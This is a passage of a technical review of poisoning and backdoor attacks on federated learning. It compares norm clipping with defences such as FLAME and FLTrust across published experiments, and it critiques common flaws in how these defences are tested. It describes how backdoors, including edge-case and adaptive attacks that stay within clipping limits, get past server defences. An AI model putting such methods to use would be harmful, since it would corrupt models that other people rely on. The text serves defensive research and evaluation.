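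The table extends the calculation to 500 rounds with 50 clients per round. The last column shows the expected upper limit on the total push in a flat direction when the server clips updates to τ.

| Malicious clients in the population | Share of rounds with at least one | Such rounds out of 500 | Limit on total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.05ητ |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 24 | 0.5ητ |
| 1% | 39% | 197 | 5ητ |
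| 10% | 99.5% | 497 | 50ητ |

With plain averaging, one malicious client can overwrite the whole model in a single round, so the number of rounds that include an attacker matters most. Sampling more clients per round raises that number. If 1% of clients were malicious, sampling 500 per round instead of 50 would put an attacker in more than 99% of rounds.

With clipping, the number of clients sampled per round hardly matters. Attackers appear more often in a larger sample, but each has a smaller share of the average, so the expected limit on their total push is the same. In experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the number of clients per round likewise had no noticeable effect on the attacks they tested, except for model poisoning against plain averaging.

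Random sampling also makes tests noisy when attackers are rare. At a malicious fraction of 0.01%, about 8% of 500-round runs would contain no attacker, and any defence would look perfect in them. The tester can repeat the run with many seeds or have an attacker appear at regular intervals. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tried both random sampling and regular intervals and found similar results, though attacks at regular intervals were slightly more effective.

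### Early tests against backdoors

Sun and colleagues' experiment made norm clipping a standard baseline defence. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images each, and trained a small convolutional network with 30 clients per round and a server step size of 1. The attackers wanted the model to classify 7s written by 30 specific people as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, which made the attack harder.

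In the main comparison, one malicious client took part in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of clients being malicious, and it knew the clipping radius. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A radius of 3 stopped the backdoor and hardly affected accuracy on other images. A radius of 5 did not stop it, although adding a little random noise to the model then helped. These radii limited how far the attacker could move the model in one round, ηδτ, to 0.1 and 0.17 respectively, which is a narrow margin for a designer who has to choose τ in advance.

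The attack also became much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. Sun and colleagues noted that their attack might not be the strongest within the norm limit, especially if attackers planned over several rounds.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeats this experiment and adds two text tasks. On the digits, the undefended model output the attackers' answer about 88% of the time after 300 rounds, while its general accuracy fell only from 94% to 92%. Norm clipping was less effective on text. With a clipping radius of 10, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time. In a model that classified the sentiment of short messages, the attack succeeded about 43% of the time with a radius of 15, and adding noise reduced this to 35%.

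An earlier paper, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), reported a worse tradeoff, in which clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. The attack worked when at least 5% of the clients in a single round were malicious. Together, these results suggest that the digits were a fairly easy case, and that a radius that works on one task is weak evidence of what will work on another.

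### The case for simple defences

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most tests assume far too many attackers. Some assume that a quarter of clients are malicious, which for a keyboard app with a billion installations would mean controlling 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy and break into devices, rent a botnet or compromise a popular app, then avoid detection and keep up with changes to the training software. An attacker with that much access might profit more from stealing passwords. For large populations of devices, the researchers consider a malicious fraction of up to 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires deeper access to the device.

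They tested untargeted attacks on three tasks:

- Handwritten characters, with 34,000 clients, 50 per round, 500 rounds and a small convolutional network called LeNet.
- CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 clients, 25 per round, 1,000 rounds and a larger convolutional network, VGG9.
- Shopping records, with 5,000 clients, 25 per round, 500 rounds and a fully connected network.

Clients' data differed in all three datasets. With norm clipping and at most 1% malicious clients, every attack reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when the attackers knew the clipping radius and sent updates as large as it allowed. With 10% malicious clients, clipping gave about as much protection as the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 and more on the handwritten characters. Clipping also needs much less computation than rules such as Multi-Krum, which compare every pair of updates. Against data poisoning, limiting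 how much data each client could contribute was highly effective.

Clipping did worse in a longer test. After 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, it had lost almost 5% in accuracy, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean had lost none. This fits the earlier calculation that small malicious updates can accumulate even when each one stays within the permitted limit.

The paper doesn't give the clipping radius, so other researchers can't tell how much the result depends on it. Its figures for plain averaging also conflict. For model poisoning by 0.01% of clients on handwritten characters, the introduction reports a drop of ten percentage points, but the results section reports about two. The CIFAR-10 tests use 1,000 clients, and 0.01% of that is a tenth of a client, so results for that fraction can't describe a fixed group of attackers.

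Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider consortia of up to about 100 organisations, in which every member takes part in every round. Data poisoning had no effect in this setting, even with plain averaging. They dismiss model poisoning as impractical because an attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital and keep access, or persuade a member to breach its contract. This is plausible, but the low percentages of compromised participants no longer apply, because one compromised member in a consortium of 20 is 5%.

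### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They tested every combination of 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms, and data that was either similar or different across clients, 2,040 settings in total. LeNet-5 classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10 images. The table gives averages in per cent. "Attack success" covers seven attacks, mostly backdoors, designed to produce particular wrong answers.

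| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 | 74.1 | 59.8 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

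Norm clipping raised accuracy under model poisoning by 15.5 percentage points on MNIST and 8.2 on CIFAR-10, but gave almost no protection against targeted attacks. On MNIST, those attacks succeeded on three quarters of the attackers' inputs despite clipping. The model still classified 91.5% of ordinary images correctly, so measuring general accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

Results also differed widely between settings, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10 with similar client data, clipping reduced attack success from 72.2% to 54.0% when clients took one local step per round. When they took several steps, attack success was 53.2% with clipping and 41.6% without it.

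FLAME and FLTrust, which did better overall, limit the length of updates but also check their direction. FLAME removes updates that point in unusual directions, clips the rest to the median length and adds noise. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update on a small, clean dataset. It gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction, and scales every client update to the length of its own. A length limit may therefore be more useful when combined with other defences than on its own.

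The benchmark's results may not hold for a large population of phones, because every client in the benchmark takes part in every round. Even the lowest fraction of malicious clients that Zhang and colleagues tested, 10%, is 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. The clipping radius appears only in the benchmark's code. The paper reports accuracy without an attack only as an average over all defences, so readers can't tell how much clipping alone reduces accuracy.

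Wu and colleagues tested their detection method, FedGraM, in 2025 with 500 clients, sampling 50 per round. They compared it with 13 other defences, including norm clipping, and report that existing defences did poorly against some of the attacks when clients' data differed. On CIFAR-10, raising the share of malicious clients from 5% to 15% cut the accuracy of CRFL, which clips the model and adds noise, from 68% to 28% under one attack and to 33% under another. FedGraM stayed close to 73% in both cases. The CRFL figures measure its whole procedure and don't show how clipping individual updates would have performed.

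### Realistic numbers or adaptive attackers

A year after Sun and colleagues asked whether anyone could really backdoor federated learning, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues answered in *Attack of the Tails* that it was possible. They proposed backdoors for "edge cases", inputs so rare that honest clients' data hardly correct the model's answers. One version of the attack keeps its updates within a known norm limit. The paper's NeurIPS (2020) meta-review also credits it with a proof that detecting backdoors can be hard. In the 2025 benchmark, edge-case attacks succeeded 60% of the time on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences.

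The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks on general accuracy, and they accept that a simple backdoor attack can succeed against state-of-the-art defences. The attackers in their tests also knew the radius and adapted to it. One can believe both that clipping protects general accuracy when attackers are very rare and that it doesn't reliably stop backdoors.

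The fraction of malicious clients is the main point still in dispute. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service already blocks mass registration of fake clients. If it doesn't, an attacker can register fake clients instead of breaking into phones, and their cost argument fails. They reply that such a service should fix its registration before it uses federated learning. This is sound advice, but it doesn't help estimate the risk to a system that hasn't followed it.

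It is also an open question how much accuracy loss is acceptable. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves argue that a drop in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a company and could go unnoticed for a long time. By that standard, a loss of almost 5% after 5,000 rounds is not obviously negligible.

For an app with well-protected registration, a low fraction of malicious clients is the right main case, provided the test includes backdoors. The benchmark is a better guide for a small consortium or a service that anyone can join. Either way, at least one simulated attacker should know the defence and adapt to it. When Wu and colleagues tested FedGraM this way, an attack designed to evade its filter reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 22% when clients had similar data. Adding a trimmed mean after the filter restored accuracy to 72%. Attacks are also stronger when they are consistent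 across rounds, so the attacker should be able to plan more than one round ahead.

### Common faults in tests

A radius tuned on one attack may be wrong for the next. In the running example, suppose the tester simulates only malicious clients that push the model up. The best radius then appears to be 1.5, because the upward push cancels the bias from clipping and leaves the model at the honest optimum. If real attackers push down, a radius of 1.5 gives a suboptimality of 0.125, four times that of the best radius, 2.25. The tester should choose the radius τ using some attacks and then evaluate it on others, including one that adapts to the chosen value.

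Testing with the same kind of data on every client makes small radii look much better than they are. If all 18 honest clients in the example had a best value of 1, a radius of 0.5 would limit the suboptimality under attack to 0.0015. With the example's actual two groups, the same radius gives 0.35, more than 200 times as much, because clipping removes most of the smaller group's disagreement with the larger one.

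Short tests miss the slow damage that builds up in flat directions. Reporting the highest accuracy from any round, as Shejwalkar et al. and Wu et al. do, can also hide this damage, since a model that peaks early and then deteriorates still gets a good score. Reporting the full accuracy curve, or at least the final accuracy, avoids this.

Mistakes in the defence's code can also invalidate a comparison. Wu and colleagues print the norm-clipping formula with the inverted ratio described earlier, though this may be only a misprint. Testing the function on one update of norm 10τ and another of norm τ/10 would quickly reveal this error in the code.

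Finally, many tests have no clean baseline. In the example with a radius of 1.5, clipping alone gives a suboptimality of 0.031, and the upward attack reduces it to zero because it happens to correct the error that clipping introduced. A tester who measured only the suboptimality under attack would conclude that the defence is perfect.
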